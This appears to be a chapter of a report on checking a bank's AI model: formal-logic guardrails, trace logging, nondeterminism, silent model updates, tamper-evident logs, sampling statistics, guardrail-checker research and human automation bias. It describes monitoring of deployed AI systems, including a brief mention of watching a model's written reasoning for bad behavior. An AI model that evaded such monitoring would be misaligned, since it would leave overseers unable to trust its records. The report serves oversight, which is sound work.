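Software can also use formal logic to prove that a statement follows from written rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes one such product. The bank writes its policy as rules about variables, such as the type of contract, the amount repaid and the fee. Language models translate the customer's question and the assistant's answer into statements about these variables. A separate program then checks whether the statements are consistent with the rules.

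AWS lists three verdicts: "Valid", "Invalid" and "No Data". According to AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, the system can also report that it cannot assess a claim, for example because two of the bank's rules conflict. This is useful because staff can then correct the policy.

The weak point is the translation from prose into logic. Suppose the assistant tells a customer with an older mortgage contract that repaying 5,000 is free, when the bank's rules make this true only for newer contracts. The program can prove the answer wrong, but if the translation mistakenly records a newer contract, it can prove just as rigorously that the answer is right. Vague wording such as "there is usually nothing to pay" also causes trouble, because it doesn't specify a fee.

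AWS does not treat the translation as proved. *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningTranslation* gives each translation a confidence score between 0 and 1, and customers can adjust the minimum score they will accept. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls customers' descriptions of their variables "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". AWS also advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", but this is a test result, so the bank would have to measure the rate on its own questions.

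The bank can avoid some of these mistakes by taking the contract type, the balance and earlier repayments from its own records, so that only the answer has to be translated into logic. But if the records contain every relevant fact, the bank can calculate the fee and insert it into a fixed sentence, which needs no translation. Logic is more useful when many rules interact and the assistant has to explain the result in its own words, for example when a customer asks whether they qualify for a payment holiday. AWS acknowledges that the method cannot handle ambiguous situations and does not suit subjective decisions that need human judgment, so it is unsuitable for most questions about suitable advice.

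The table shows the strongest guarantee available for some policies that a bank might want.

| Policy | Strongest guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No output contains 16 digits in a row | Proof | The filter checks every output |
| No payment above 1,000 without approval | Proof | The monitor sees every payment and can stop it |
| No more than 5,000 a day to one recipient | Proof | The same, plus a reliable clock |
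| An agent's program never makes a transfer | Proof, if a monitor watches it run | The program has no unmonitored route to the payment system |
| A stated fee matches the customer's contract | Proof, if code calculates the fee and inserts it | The records are correct and the system understood the question |
| An answer in free prose agrees with written rules | Proof for the logic, test result for the translation | The rules are complete and the translation is accurate |
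| No answer contains a false claim | Statistical bound on the share of answers that do | New questions resemble the sample, and the model and settings stay the same |
| No message contains toxic text | Statistical bound on the share missed | People can label examples consistently, and new messages resemble them |
| No customer receives unsuitable advice | Usually only a test result | Qualified reviewers know the customer's circumstances and agree on what is unsuitable |

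## What logs and monitoring reveal, and what they leave out

Some false statements will still reach customers. If a customer complains about an answer, the bank needs a complete trace of that conversation to explain the answer. It also needs records to find wrong answers that nobody has complained about, which means picking out about 1,000 conversations from 100,000 that look much the same.

### What a trace has to contain

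Suppose the customer with the older mortgage contract reads that there is no fee, repays 5,000, and finds a charge of 100 on the annual statement. The customer complains nine months after the conversation, and the bank has to work out what the assistant told the customer and why.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for the data that software records about its own operation, so that monitoring tools can exchange it. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers language models and divides a trace into spans, one for each operation, such as a document search, a model call or a tool call. The table compares what the bank needs with the fields in that document and in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, a list of field names.

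| What the bank needs | What it would show | OpenTelemetry field |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages | Whether the customer mentioned the older contract | Yes, off by default |
| Version of the prompt template | Which instructions the model received | Prompt name and full instructions (the latter off by default), no version number |
| Retrieved text as it then stood | Which fee rule the model read | Document identifier and relevance score, off by default |
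| Model version and settings | What produced the answer | Model requested, model that answered, temperature and other settings |
| Guardrail verdicts | Which checks ran and what they found | No dedicated field, though a general one for evaluation scores could serve |
| Tool calls | Whether the assistant looked up the contract | Tool name; inputs and results off by default |
| Text displayed | What the customer actually read | Only the model's output, off by default |
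| What the person did | Whether the customer approved the transfer | None |

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record prompts and answers because they are often large and sensitive. If the bank installs standard tools and keeps the default settings, it will know how long each model call took and how many tokens it used, but not what the customer asked or read.

The document identifier can also mislead an investigator. If staff replace the fee schedule every January but keep the same identifier, the trace will lead to the new schedule even if the assistant used the old one. To prevent this, the bank can either store the passage or give every version a permanent identifier and keep the old versions. Khatchadourian and Franco propose "bi-temporal" audit trails for financial firms, which record both when a fact took effect and when it entered the system. Such a trail would show, for example,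 that a new fee applied from January 1 but reached the assistant's documents on January 9.

The bank should record when a guardrail passes an answer as well as when it blocks one, along with the score, the threshold and the filter version. If it records only blocks, a missing entry could mean that the answer passed or that the filter never ran. It should also record the answer as displayed, because an output filter may have replaced the model's text.

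For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing sensitive or large text separately and putting only a reference to it in the trace. Engineers can then study delays and faults without reading customers' messages. But the bank has to keep the text and the traces for the same period, or some traces will eventually refer to text that has been deleted.

These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by August 21. The bank should therefore record which version it used, since a field may be renamed before someone needs it.

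The records are also likely to be scattered among the bank's app, its document search, its payment system and its model supplier. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists fragmented logging as a barrier to monitoring. The report, written for the US standards agency NIST, followed three workshops and a review of 87 papers. The usual remedy is to attach one identifier to a request and pass it through every system. This doesn't help with conversations outside those systems. Workshop participants were also concerned about employees using personal accounts to ask AI services work questions.

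### Why asking again may not reproduce the answer

A bank may not be able to recover a missing part of the trace by sending the same question again, because other customers' requests can change the answer even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines showed. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by keeping one request the same and changing the others in its batch. With ordinary batching, the outputs matched in only 52.59% of comparisons. In a separate study of 188 requests that called tools, changing the batch altered the tool call itself in two cases, which for a bank could mean a different payment instruction.

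On one type of chip, the output varied even when the request ran alone. In their tests, Qi and colleagues eliminated the variation by fixing the shape of the calculation and excluding chip functions that gave unstable results. Their guarantee holds only for the same hardware, software and batch size, so a bank would have to control the server to rely on it.

Firms eventually replace their hardware, which can change the verdicts of even a fully reproducible system. When Suzuki moved such a system to a different model of chip, 34 of 776 verdicts changed. Manufacturers must keep technical documents for implantable devices for at least 15 years, while suppliers of hosted models retire old versions on a few months' notice. Suzuki therefore recommends archiving the model, its drivers and its software along with the records. A firm can do this only if it runs the model itself.

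A supplier may also change a model without changing its name. *Silent Updates* (2026) defines a silent update as an undisclosed change that materially affects what users experience. The model itself may stay the same while the supplier alters a safety filter or the rule for choosing which model handles a request.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for such changes from outside. Some suppliers return the probability that the model gave to a token, and a shift in these probabilities can reveal a change that is not yet visible in the text. The researchers checked 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. Of these changes, 34 affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be more stable. The paper reports replies from two suppliers, which both said they could not share details, so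 most of the changes remain unconfirmed.

Documents and customer records change too. If the bank has corrected its fee schedule since the conversation, asking again tests the corrected system.

Replay is still useful when the bank has kept the full prompt and can run the same model. The bank could send that prompt 100 times. If 95 answers state that there is no fee, the fault probably lies in the prompt or the passages, and other customers with older contracts have probably received the same answer. If only two do, this customer may have received a wrong answer that the model rarely gives.

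### Why a model's explanation is weak evidence

An employee could also ask the model why it gave that answer. The model would produce a plausible explanation, but it would be new text based on the question and the old answer, because the model has no record of the calculations that produced that answer nine months earlier.

Reasoning that the model wrote before its answer is better evidence, because the answer builds on it, but it may still leave out what decided the result. In one of Suzuki's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 had to judge whether a study of blood glucose meters had used at least two meters and taken at least ten measurements per glucose level with each. In one run it answered "Satisfied" because the study had used ten meters. In the next it answered "Not satisfied" because there were fewer than ten measurements. The other three runs that day returned "Cannot determine". Each reason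 reads like a full explanation, but all five requests were identical, so something else made the verdicts differ, probably the random choice of tokens or the server's arithmetic.

The bank can test a suspected cause by changing it. It could run the stored prompt 100 times with the passage about newer contracts and 100 times without it. If removing the passage reduces the number of "no fee" answers from 95 to 10, the passage probably caused the error, whatever the model's explanation. Rao and colleagues cite research in which monitoring a model's written reasoning showed early promise for spotting bad behavior. An investigator can use such reasoning as a lead and then check it by experiment.

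### Showing that nobody altered the record

If the trace supports the bank's case, the customer may suspect that someone edited it. A hash chain makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different code. For each record rᵢ, the software computes

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

where H is the hash function and hᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous record. If someone changes record 500, its code no longer matches, and neither does any code after it. Suzuki's system stores its assessments in this way.

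A person who controls the whole log could edit record 500 and then recalculate every later code. To make such an edit detectable, the bank can send the latest code to an outside party, such as its auditor, every day. An edited log would no longer produce the code that the auditor holds. Write-once storage instead blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting a record until a set date.

Neither a hash chain nor write-once storage shows that the log is complete or accurate. If the software never recorded the retrieved passage, crashed before it recorded a conversation, or recorded something false, the chain is still valid and write-once storage preserves the gap or error.

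To check for missing records, the bank needs a count from a source other than the log. If its supplier billed it for 312,000 model calls in March and the log contains 309,500, 2,500 are missing. The bank can also match the transfers in its payment system against the approvals in the log. These comparisons find missing records but not missing fields within a record, so someone also has to read a few traces.

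### How long errors take to surface

Even a complete log reveals an error only when a person or program examines the right entry. Firms mostly rely on samples, automated scores, drift alarms and complaints to find errors.

Employees who read 300 random conversations a month may find an error within a few weeks, but any given wrong answer has only a 0.3% chance of being in the sample. A judge model can score every conversation overnight, but it would probably pass the grounded statement about the fee.

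Complaints can reveal errors that a judge misses, though often months later. Rao and colleagues report that users tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and that people may not report a problem if doing so takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Some errors are unlikely ever to cause a complaint. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that early repayment costs 2%, the customer may leave the money in savings and pay more mortgage interest. The customer then never sees a charge on a statement that would show the answer was wrong.

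A drift alarm goes off when a measurement moves away from its usual level. Suppose the bank uses the judge model from the earlier example, which catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 3% of good ones. On a normal day it flags about 126 of 3,333 answers, with a standard deviation of 11. To avoid false alarms, the bank sets the alarm at 159 flags, three standard deviations above normal.

If the assistant's error rate suddenly doubled from 1% to 2%, the judge would flag an average of about 151 answers a day. The count would reach the alarm threshold of 159 on only about one day in four, so the alarm would take about four days on average to go off. By then, customers would have received roughly 130 more wrong answers than usual. If the problem affected only older contracts and added 50 wrong answers a month, the judge would flag at most one or two more answers a day, and the alarm would probably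 never go off.

The bank can detect its supplier's changes to the model sooner if it sends the same test questions every day. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the text the model returns, not its probabilities, and costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives. The researchers ran it on 131 services from 34 suppliers.

Such a test shows that the model has changed, but not whether the change matters to the bank. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes "negative flips", in which a new version performs better on average but gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. The paper also says that "detection alone is not governance", since someone has to decide what to do next. The bank's daily test should therefore include questions about mortgage fees with known answers, and the bank should decide in advance how many wrong answers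 will make it switch the feature off.

The bank has an even better check for fees. Whenever it charges an early-repayment fee, software can search the log for any fee the assistant quoted to that customer and compare the two amounts. This would catch the 100 charge on the day it occurred, before the customer saw a statement. Most errors have no later event to check them against. Rao and colleagues note that the correct answers needed for comparison are often late, expensive or unavailable.

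### What a clean sample proves

Suppose employees read 300 random conversations and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

A high error rate would make a clean sample unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance is 5%. For a sample of n conversations,

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

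n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If the bank checks 300 conversations and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1% (3/300). At 100,000 conversations a month, that could mean up to about 1,000 wrong answers.

The table applies the rule to lower rates, assuming that each review takes three minutes.

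| Error rate to rule out | Wrong answers a month at that rate | Chance that 300 reviews include at least one | Clean reviews needed | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 95% | 300 | 15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 26% | 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 3% | 30,000 | 1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 15,000 |

A random sample of 300 conversations would miss an error that occurs once in 10,000 about 97% of the time. Reading 300 every month helps only if the system stays the same, because the count of conversations reviewed has to restart when the model or fee schedule changes.

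The rule assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises from 1% to 1.25%. If they lack the customer's contract, they will miss nearly all errors like the one about the fee, so a clean sample is almost no evidence that such errors are rare.

The same arithmetic applies to reproducibility tests. Some commercial models in Suzuki's test gave the same verdict on all 70 requests over a day. This supports only the claim that fewer than 4.2% of such requests would get a different verdict in the same test.

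Employees can find more errors by reading the conversations the judge flagged. In the example, about 21% of flagged answers are wrong, so 300 of them would contain about 64 errors, compared with three in a random sample. But these would all be errors the judge can recognize. About 200 wrong answers remain among the 96,230 it did not flag, and 300 random conversations from that group would most likely contain none. The bank needs flagged conversations to find errors to fix, and a random sample to estimate how many errors there are.

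### The Pieces settlement

In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same threshold. The Attorney General alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

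Pieces denied wrongdoing, said it had reported its rate accurately, and paid no penalty. Under the settlement, it must either explain clearly what its figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement ends after five years and the Attorney General can cancel it after one.

To support its claim at 95% confidence, Pieces would have needed to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe hallucinations, according to the rule of three. It had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, so there were enough to sample, but qualified people would have had to compare 300,000 of them with the patients' records. Software could have searched more summaries than people could read, but someone would then have had to measure how many errors the software missed.

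The figure also depends on whether Pieces counted sentences or summaries. If each summary has 30 sentences, one severe hallucination per 100,000 sentences would mean about one in every 3,300 summaries, or roughly 1,600 in 5.4 million. One per 100,000 summaries would mean only 54 in 5.4 million. The figure depends on the definition of "severe" too, and Pieces said that the industry lacked a system for classifying the risk of hallucinations and that it was developing one. None of this shows that the company's claim was false. A hospital given such a figure should ask how many summaries people checked, how they chose them, and what they counted as severe.

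### Keeping records and protecting privacy

A trace detailed enough to explain the mortgage answer contains the customer's questions, contract, balance and payments. Data minimization, the principle behind Ryt Bank's practice of discarding prompts after each session, is a reason to delete such records early.

The example bank cannot just choose the shortest retention period. US securities regulators have no retention rule specific to AI, according to panelists quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026), so existing recordkeeping rules generally apply. The bank also needs the trace to answer complaints, and some errors stay hidden until a customer receives an annual statement. If the bank deleted conversations after 90 days, it could not investigate the conversation in the example.

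Masking names and account numbers lowers the privacy risk but can remove the information that explains an error. For example, an investigator who can't see the contract number may be unable to tell that the contract was an older one. The bank could avoid this by recording the contract type in a separate field before masking the number. Masking also doesn't protect privacy completely. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that the times and details of someone's activities can identify them even without a name.

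Separate storage also lets the bank keep the technical trace for years, delete most conversation text once the usual period for complaints has passed, and keep the text of disputed conversations until it has resolved the disputes. If the hash chain contains only a code for each text, the bank can delete the text without breaking the chain, but it can then no longer show what the text was.

Staff may also be forbidden to read the conversations. A hospital's contract may rule out human review, and some AI suppliers offer services in which they keep no prompts and their employees can't see them. The firm can still count blocks, delays and faults, but the sampling described above depends on people reading conversations. If the sample includes only customers who have given permission, its error rate may not apply to the others.

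### Judging a guardrail without reading the messages

Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, looked for a way around this problem at Microsoft. They trained or instructed a second model, the checker, to predict whether a guardrail had made the right decision about a message. In one version, the checker could read the message but no person could. In a stricter version, the checker received only a fingerprint, a string of ones and zeros that roughly represents the message's meaning, with random noise added to protect privacy.

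The researchers used 13 public collections of harmful requests, attacks and harmless messages. They repeatedly prepared the checker on 12 collections and tested it on the one left out. This imitates the situation of a firm that has labeled test data but no labels for its own customers' messages. The table shows how often three guardrails were right and how often a checker correctly judged their decisions. A checker that always trusted the guardrail would score the same as the guardrail.

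| Guardrail | Guardrail's decisions that were right | Best checker with the message | Checker with only a fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 72% |

A checker that could read the message was clearly useful, but the fingerprints added little. The best results came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with instructions and ten examples, so a firm could use this method only if it was allowed to send the messages to such a model.

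Some checkers also gave a probability that each decision was right. These probabilities ranked decisions fairly well. With the best rankings, a firm could accept the 37.5% to 52% of decisions rated most likely to be right, and 15% of those would be wrong. But even in the best case, the checker's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Faulkner and colleagues conclude that the method can help identify decisions that need a second look, but should not be used to estimate a guardrail's overall accuracy.

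The example bank could use such a checker to look for missed attacks. It would probably not find the wrong mortgage fee, since the researchers tested only judgments about harmful content and attacks. It also cannot replace the random sample, because it does not give the reliable overall error rate the bank needs.

### Can an outsider rebuild a randomly chosen answer?

The bank can test its system's observability by asking someone who did not build or run the assistant to reconstruct one of its answers. This person could be an employee from another department or an auditor. An auditor would also need evidence about how the controls operated.

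The outsider picks a random conversation from at least nine months ago, because most systems can reconstruct one from the same day. The outsider should pick it from a source other than the log, such as the supplier's bill or the app's login records, because conversations the log missed can't be picked from the log itself.

Using only the stored records, and without help from the developers, the outsider then tries to answer these questions:

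- What exactly did the customer type, and what appeared on the screen?
- Which passages and customer records did the model receive, in the wording of that day?
- Which model, settings and prompt template produced the answer?
- Which guardrails ran, and what did each one find?
- Which tools did the assistant call, and what did they return?
- What did the customer or the reviewing employee do next?
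- Was the answer correct, and if it was wrong, where did the error begin?

The outsider does not need to reproduce the model's exact words. For the mortgage complaint, it would be enough to find the displayed statement that there was no fee, the passage about newer contracts, and the record showing that this customer had an older contract.

The bank should repeat the test on several conversations and report how many the outsider could rebuild and how long each took. Some should contain known errors, so that the outsider also has to find the cause of a wrong answer. By the rule of three, if the outsider rebuilds 30 randomly chosen answers without a failure, the bank can claim only that fewer than about 10% of its answers are impossible to rebuild. If an attempt fails, for example because someone has overwritten the fee schedule, the bank can fix the fault before the next complaint.

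## Whether people told to verify do so

A log can show that the warning was on screen when the customer read about the mortgage fee, but not whether the customer looked at the warning or knew what to check the answer against.

### Five steps to a caught error

A warning prevents harm only if the reader notices it, believes it applies to this answer, can check the answer, takes the time to do so, and finds the error. The table follows the example bank's 1,000 materially wrong answers a month through these steps. The percentages are illustrative, and each is a share of the customers who completed the previous step.

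| Step | Share who complete it | Wrong answers still on the way to being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the warning | 60% | 600 |
| Believes it applies to this answer | 50% | 300 |
| Is able to check, for example by finding the contract | 50% | 150 |
| Takes the time | 50% | 75 |
| Finds the error | 70% | 53 |

Customers catch only about 5% of the errors, although at least half of those who reach each step complete it. If the bank made the warning so large that everyone noticed it, customers would still catch only 88 of the 1,000 errors. If 90% completed each step, they would catch 59% of the errors (0.9⁵). To catch 90%, about 98% would have to complete each step.

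An experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) gives a rough measure of how often people open sources and then correct a wrong answer. Each of 308 US adults answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant, which was wrong half the time. Half of its answers came with links to real, mostly accurate sources. Participants received a wrong answer with links 616 times. They opened a link in 154 of those cases and then answered correctly in about 57 (37%), which is 9% of the 616. In other cases participants rejected the wrong answer without opening a link, but they could have guessed, since each question had only two possible answers. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link.

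### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it among clinicians using decision software. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads heart tracings. When the software wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases.

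*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 is probably far more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product, so the figures do not carry over directly to practice.

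*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

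The doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the two groups did equally well on the rest, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been even larger.

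The trial did not test a warning, but 20 hours of training is a much stronger intervention than a line of text under a chat window. The doctors also had the expertise to check, other diagnostic resources and an average of more than 12 minutes per case. The mortgage customer probably has none of these advantages.

### What a disclaimer changes

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested a disclaimer directly. Its 400 participants, recruited online, answered two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars. They first answered alone, then answered again after seeing advice written by GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong.

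One group saw the advice alone, and another saw it followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third group saw the advice with highlights on the words to which the model had given a low probability. The last group saw advice that argued for an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the advised answer on a logic question when their first answer differed from it.

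| Version of the advice | Switched to wrong advice | Switched to correct advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 66% |
| With disclaimer | 44% | 71% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 52% |
| Answer implied but not stated | 37% | 58% |

This is good evidence that a warning can help. The disclaimer added little reading time, and it was the only version that significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad. The other two versions made people more skeptical of wrong advice, but apparently of correct advice too.

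But the benefit was limited. People still switched to wrong advice 44% of the time, and the groups' final scores on the logic questions did not differ significantly. No version significantly improved people's ability to judge the advice on the jars. Participants could not look anything up, so the experiment measured only whether a disclaimer made them think again, not whether it made them verify.

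The typical participant saw the disclaimer four times in under ten minutes, whereas a bank's customers may see the same disclaimer for years. Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade because of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that usually turns out to be unnecessary. At the example bank, 99 of every 100 conversations are free of material errors, so customers have good reason to ignore the warning.

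### When the model expresses doubt

A model can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers that began "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's".

Microsoft's design guide *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In the experiment behind this advice, 404 participants answered eight medical questions. Most participants used an AI search tool that gave wrong answers to four of the questions. They were right 63.9% of the time with the tool's ordinary answers and 72.8% of the time when some answers began with first-person doubt. Impersonal wording such as "It's unclear, but" had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Participants who had no AI tool and mostly searched the web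 were right 74.2% of the time, so first-person doubt only made up for most of the harm from a poor tool. It also made people less willing to use the tool.

A model's expressions of doubt are useful only if they appear mainly on wrong answers. The model that told the mortgage customer there was no fee had been given a clear, official passage, so it would probably have expressed no doubt. Microsoft also warns that measures against overreliance "can backfire" and tells designers to test them with their own users.

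### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers also become worse at finding errors when they rarely encounter them, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search artificial images of baggage for forbidden objects. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

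Experts show the same effect. In an experiment described in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images were mixed into their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common. The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In a baggage-search game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the example bank's assistant gave 50 customers a month a false answer about older contracts, that error would occur in 0.05% of conversations.

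Researchers have proposed that people miss rare targets because they stop searching sooner, need stronger evidence before they report one, or direct less attention to its features. Some misses happen because people respond too quickly. These experiments used images, so the size of the effect on people who read AI answers is uncertain. But a reviewer who has read 200 correct answers in a row could easily start to skim.

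Better models could therefore make human checking less effective, although the overall result would usually still improve. Suppose reviewers miss 12% of 1,000 errors, so 120 get through. If a new model makes only 100 errors and reviewers miss 30% of them, 30 get through. After a tenfold fall in errors, more can get through than before only if reviewers previously missed fewer than 10%, because the total remaining is only a tenth of the original number.

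A firm may overestimate its reviewers if it tests them on a batch in which half the answers are wrong, because they may catch many more errors than they would in daily work. Errors were also more common in the trial with doctors in Pakistan, at three in six, than they would be in practice, where doctors might be even less alert to them.

### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings provide evidence from outside the laboratory. In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026). Courts and bar associations have since issued many warnings, but Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and professional courses. A court rule now requires filers to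 verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited" (UNC Law Library, *Handling Hallucinations*, 2026).

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about such material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported 712 decisions in late December 2025. By October 10, 2026, the database listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). A separate UK tracker had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

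These counts show that a professional duty and repeated warnings do not make everyone check, even though anyone can look up whether a case exists and Hicks describes free tools for it. However, most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, who may not have known about the warnings or how to find a court decision.

The counts do not measure how often people fail to check, because the total number of documents filed with help from AI is unknown. The 2,184 failures would be about 2% of 100,000 such documents, but about 0.02% of ten million. In a statement quoted in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin says that the database covers only legal decisions, not all fake citations or all AI use in court. It therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. The threefold growth since December could reflect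 careless checking, but also more use of AI, more alert judges or a more thorough search by Charlotin.

The use of AI is also sometimes only inferred. An entry for a UK immigration decision of November 2025 records one fabricated case and four misrepresented ones, but lists the AI tool only as "Implied". Looking up the citations would expose the fabricated case, but someone would have to read the other four cases to see that the filing misrepresented them.

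### Designs that improve checking

Supporters of human review can argue that most of these failures come from poor design. A bare instruction to verify leaves all the work to the reader, and a firm can do some of that work itself.

**Linked sources.** In the experiment with the fictional assistant, adding links to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. People spent 1.39 minutes on a wrong answer with links, compared with 0.89 without. Those who opened a link took about twice as long as those who did not. The mere presence of links also made people more confident in wrong answers. The example bank could display the fee clause from the customer's contract beside the answer, so that customers don't need to click.

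**Explanations.** The same participants agreed with wrong answers slightly more often when the assistant explained its reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that explaining the reasoning behind a diagnosis helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors in radiology cases. Doctors may be better able to use an explanation, perhaps because they have the expertise to recognize a bad argument that a layperson would accept.

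A firm can make people commit to an answer before they see the model's. Bo and colleagues did this in every group, so they could not measure its benefit, but people who saw plain advice still switched to wrong answers 56% of the time. It also adds a lot of work, because people have to do the task before getting any help. Withholding the model's conclusion, a milder version, reduced the use of wrong advice on the logic questions, but in the jar task people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw plain advice.

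Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, with 72 AI-trained doctors and ChatGPT-5.1. The model's recommendations again contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a colored traffic light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than doctors who saw only the recommendations.

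The trial could not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light works more like a guardrail than a warning, because it can point to the cases that need attention. It may do less well in practice than in the trial, because the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves.

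**Seeded errors.** Airport scanners in many countries occasionally project a fake weapon into the image of a real bag and tell the operator afterwards. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested this idea on 102 students searching for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers added 50 known targets, with feedback, to 250 ordinary images, the students found more of the real targets. They also took about 8% longer to decide that an image contained none.

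In a later experiment, students searched for two different letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the planted targets. Reviewers at the bank would therefore need planted errors about older contracts as well as wrong percentages. The planted cases also made up a sixth of all the images, which would add considerably to the reviewers' workload. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that an earlier version of the method increased false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image. A bank can use the method only with its employees, because it cannot give customers false fee statements.

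Reviewers need time to check, so a firm has to allow for review in their workloads. But more time does not ensure better checking. Becker and colleagues cite research in which a forced delay before each response failed to remove the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

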